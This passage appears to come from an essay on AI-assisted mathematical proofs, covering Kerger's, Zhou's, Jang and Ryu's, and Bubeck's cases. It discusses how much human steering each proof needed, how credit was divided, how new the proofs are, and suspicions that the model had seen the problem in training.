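After Jang and Ryu announced the proof, James R. Lee sent them a single prompt with which GPT-5 Pro proved the continuous theorem on the third try. The prompt includes a suggestion to consider pairs of possible limit points. Jang and Ryu call this a mild hint, but it seems stronger, because the crucial step is to compare the energies of two such points.

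The answer they print as an example of a correct proof also has a gap. It uses a different energy, which includes minus the integral of t(f(X) − min f), and assumes this energy is bounded below. That would require the integral to be finite. Jang and Ryu say elsewhere in the paper that existing techniques can't establish this for the equation above, and conjecture that it may be false. The theorem still holds, since the argument with E_a − E_b doesn't need the integral.

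### A chain of blocks for nonconvex functions

Dongruo Zhou of Indiana University worked on a lower bound, so this case is the closest to Kerger's. The task is again to bring the gradient of a nonconvex function down to length ε, this time with a first-order oracle. If the function's Hessian changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, known methods need on the order of ε^(−7/4) queries, but the best known lower bound was ε^(−12/7). If the same holds for the third derivatives, the two bounds were ε^(−5/3) and ε^(−8/5), up to a logarithm. At ε = 10^(−6), the gaps are factors of only about 1.6 and 2.5, ignoring constants. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) raised both lower bounds to match the upper bounds.

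The earlier hard functions were chains of hidden coordinates. Each gradient reveals at most the next coordinate, and the gradient stays large until the algorithm reaches the end of the chain. In the new construction, a block of M coordinates replaces each link. The signal from one block enters the next at the first coordinate, but the nonconvex part of the function depends only on coordinates in the second half of each block. An algorithm therefore needs about M/2 queries to cross a block.

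The number of blocks N can be of order γ/ε², and M of order 1/√γ, where γ is a parameter limited by the smoothness conditions. Crossing the whole chain then takes on the order of √γ/ε² queries. Under the Hessian condition, γ can be of order √ε, which gives ε^(−7/4). Under the third-derivative condition, γ can be of order ε^(2/3), which gives ε^(−5/3).

Zhou first thought about the problem in 2019 without getting far, and returned to it in May 2026 because AI models had become better at mathematics. Zhou supplied the earlier literature and prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to look for a construction. Over several rounds, the model identified the block chain as the right direction and began to verify it. Zhou then took main responsibility for checking the proofs, simplified several of them and worked out extensions, again with the model's help.

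### How much steering each proof needed

| Case | Model | What the person gave the model | How the proof was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | A paper to improve and two sentences | By hand |
| Jang and Ryu, October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Many exchanges, with frequent corrections | By hand |
| Zhou, May and June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Earlier papers and several rounds of prompts | By hand, with the model's help |
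| Kerger, July 2026 | GPT‑5.6 Sol Pro | A ten-page prompt, then a second run for better accuracy | By hand, and in Lean for the first proof |

Bubeck's request could be short because the attached paper already contained a proof to improve. Jang and Ryu had to steer GPT-5 Pro mostly during the conversation, while Kerger put similar work into the prompt beforehand. GPT‑5.6 Sol Pro then had to do much of the filtering that Jang and Ryu had done for GPT-5 Pro.

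Lee's prompt for Nesterov's method was far shorter than Kerger's, but Lee wrote it after the solution was public, while Kerger wrote his without knowing the answer. Someone who knows the answer can steer a model toward it with one sentence.

Zhou's success also shows that GPT-5.5 Pro could find new constructions for lower bounds, even though GPT-5.5's attempts at Kerger's problem kept leaving a lemma unproved. But Zhou's model could start from an existing chain of hidden coordinates and modify it to raise an exponent by 1/28 or 1/15. Kerger's problem, with exact function values, had no comparable starting point, and the exponent had to rise from 1 to 2.

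All four cases are successes, so they can't show how often a given amount of steering is enough. Failures are harder to find, but the computer scientist Henry Yuen mentions one in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players play many copies of a quantum game at once, but whether it falls exponentially remained open. He tried GPT-5.5 on that question without much progress about a month before OpenAI produced a proof.

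### Who solved the problem

Kerger writes in his preprint that the AI model "solved the problem, not the author of this paper". He is still the preprint's only author and takes full responsibility for the proofs. These statements are compatible because he can vouch for a proof he didn't find. If it contains a mistake, he has to answer for it and correct it.

Jang and Ryu divide the credit more evenly. They say that ChatGPT generated the candidate arguments and produced the final proof, while they selected the ideas and filtered out the errors. OpenAI gives Ryu the leading role, describing him as a mathematician who used GPT‑5 to explore ideas faster. That description is reasonable given the many rounds of correction, but it would not fit Kerger's first run, which produced a complete proof without any.

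On Hacker News, some commenters thought Kerger was giving himself too little credit, because his prompt contained ten pages of advanced mathematics and drew on a year of work. Others replied that GPT‑5.6 had written much of the prompt. Both groups are right about the facts, since Sol drafted much of the text from material that Kerger had given it.

More importantly, the prompt contained neither the adversary's rule for answering queries nor the idea of a separate uncertainty set for each row. These steps turn a family of functions into a lower bound, and on this evidence the model deserves the credit for them. But without Kerger, the model would not have been given this problem in July 2026, and no one would have checked the result or explained it.

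The automated system behind Wu and colleagues' September paper ran on the same model and did nearly all the research, which suggests that less guidance from an expert might have been enough for Kerger's proof. But by then two proofs of quadratic lower bounds for exact function values were public, so the system had better starting points than Kerger's model.

Citations don't record this division of labour. Zhang and Zhang refer to "independent concurrent work by Kerger". Two papers from October 2026 build on the block chain, but neither mentions ChatGPT's part in it, which readers can learn about only from Zhou's own paper. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to randomized methods and attributes the earlier construction to Zhou. *Matching Randomized First-Order Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex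 Optimization* (2026) states that it does not claim the block-chain architecture as new.

Fortune (2026) reports that in June, before Kerger's result appeared, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which calls for guardrails on transparency, attribution and peer review. Kerger's appendix is unusually open about the model's part, but it links to the two conversations on pages hosted by OpenAI, which are less permanent than the paper. Jang and Ryu warn that their own link has the same problem, and they print the conversation in full.

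### How new the proof is

Kerger says he wouldn't describe the result as using or creating fundamentally new techniques. In his view, many lower bounds depend on finding the right family of functions and the right strategy for the adversary. After that, the rest of the proof is often not very complicated and uses existing results from convex geometry. Two of his earlier results have the same structure.

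He claims slightly more for the proof in his preprint, where he calls the product of uncertainty sets its central feature and suggests that the same mechanism may be useful for other oracles that give partial information. So the proof may well contain a reusable idea, even if every tool in it was already familiar.

People have described other AI proofs in similar terms. Jang and Ryu call their continuous proof quite simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several other researchers had missed its crucial step in earlier attempts. Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof on quantum games begins where the 2016 paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. According to Scientific American, the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture also needed surprisingly few new ideas. The magazine suggests that AI companies keep finding easy problems that only looked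 hard, and that students and experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

A Hacker News commenter who is generally sceptical of language models offers a similar explanation. The commenter thinks GPT‑5.6 is good at problems that require trying a great many approaches, but poor at unusual ideas and at recognizing when an approach won't work. The commenter also argues that much mathematical research depends on broad knowledge, stubbornness and luck rather than on brilliant insight. This fits Kerger's case fairly well, but the discovery was not trivial, since GPT-5.5 Pro had found no proof even when Kerger named the right family of functions.

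### Whether the model had seen the problem before

On Hacker News, a commenter called throwaway1707 suspected that OpenAI pays mathematicians to solve obscure problems and trains its models on the solutions for publicity. Kerger replied that he had no affiliation with OpenAI and that GPT‑5.6 was the first to solve his problem among the models he had tried. throwaway1707 accepted that Kerger wasn't involved but suggested that OpenAI could have noticed his attempts over the past year, had people solve the problem, and trained the model on their solution.

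If Kerger's account is true, he did not arrange the result with OpenAI. He can't rule out the second suspicion, because he has no access to the training data. The failures of earlier models don't settle it either, since GPT-5.6 could have succeeded because it was better at mathematics or because it had seen the answer.

Other facts make the suspicion unlikely. Kerger's chats could not have contained a complete proof, because he didn't have one. Somebody else would have had to solve the problem in secret, and another commenter points out that no mathematician has claimed such a solution. The later bounds by Wu and colleagues, which came from the same model and concern different classes of functions, would need a similar explanation. A simpler explanation is that the model had become good at this kind of problem.

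A milder possibility is that GPT‑5.6 was trained on Kerger's earlier conversations, which included his unsuccessful ideas. This would make little difference to the result, since he put his earlier ideas into the prompt anyway.

throwaway1707 also asked why only GPT models were producing such proofs and not Anthropic's Claude. That changed within days. On July 21, Fortune reported that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1939.

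Bubeck tried to rule out a leak in his experiment by choosing a paper too recent to be in GPT-5's training data and by reading the model's reasoning. Kerger couldn't read the raw reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't show it to users. Nobody can now repeat Kerger's test cleanly, since newer models may find his preprint online or learn it in training. Jang and Ryu have already had this difficulty. When they gave their problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, it searched the web and found their paper. It solved the problem again with web search forbidden, but they couldn't tell whether the published proof was in its training data.

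The suspicion that the model memorized the proof matters only for what we can conclude about the model. A memorized proof would still pass the Lean check, and the lower bound would still be true.

### Kerger's forecast

Kerger expects AI to solve the problems that existing techniques can solve, so that it will no longer make sense for researchers to work on easy or even moderately difficult ones. He thinks people will still be needed for problems that require a genuinely new approach. The first part of this forecast has held up well. At the beginning of August, Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The second part is harder to test. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra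 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but had not spent much on each. A failed attempt on a small budget doesn't show that a problem needs a new technique. Researchers also tend to learn that existing techniques were sufficient only when they see the proof, as happened with Kerger's own problem, so the forecast is of little use to them in choosing what to work on next.
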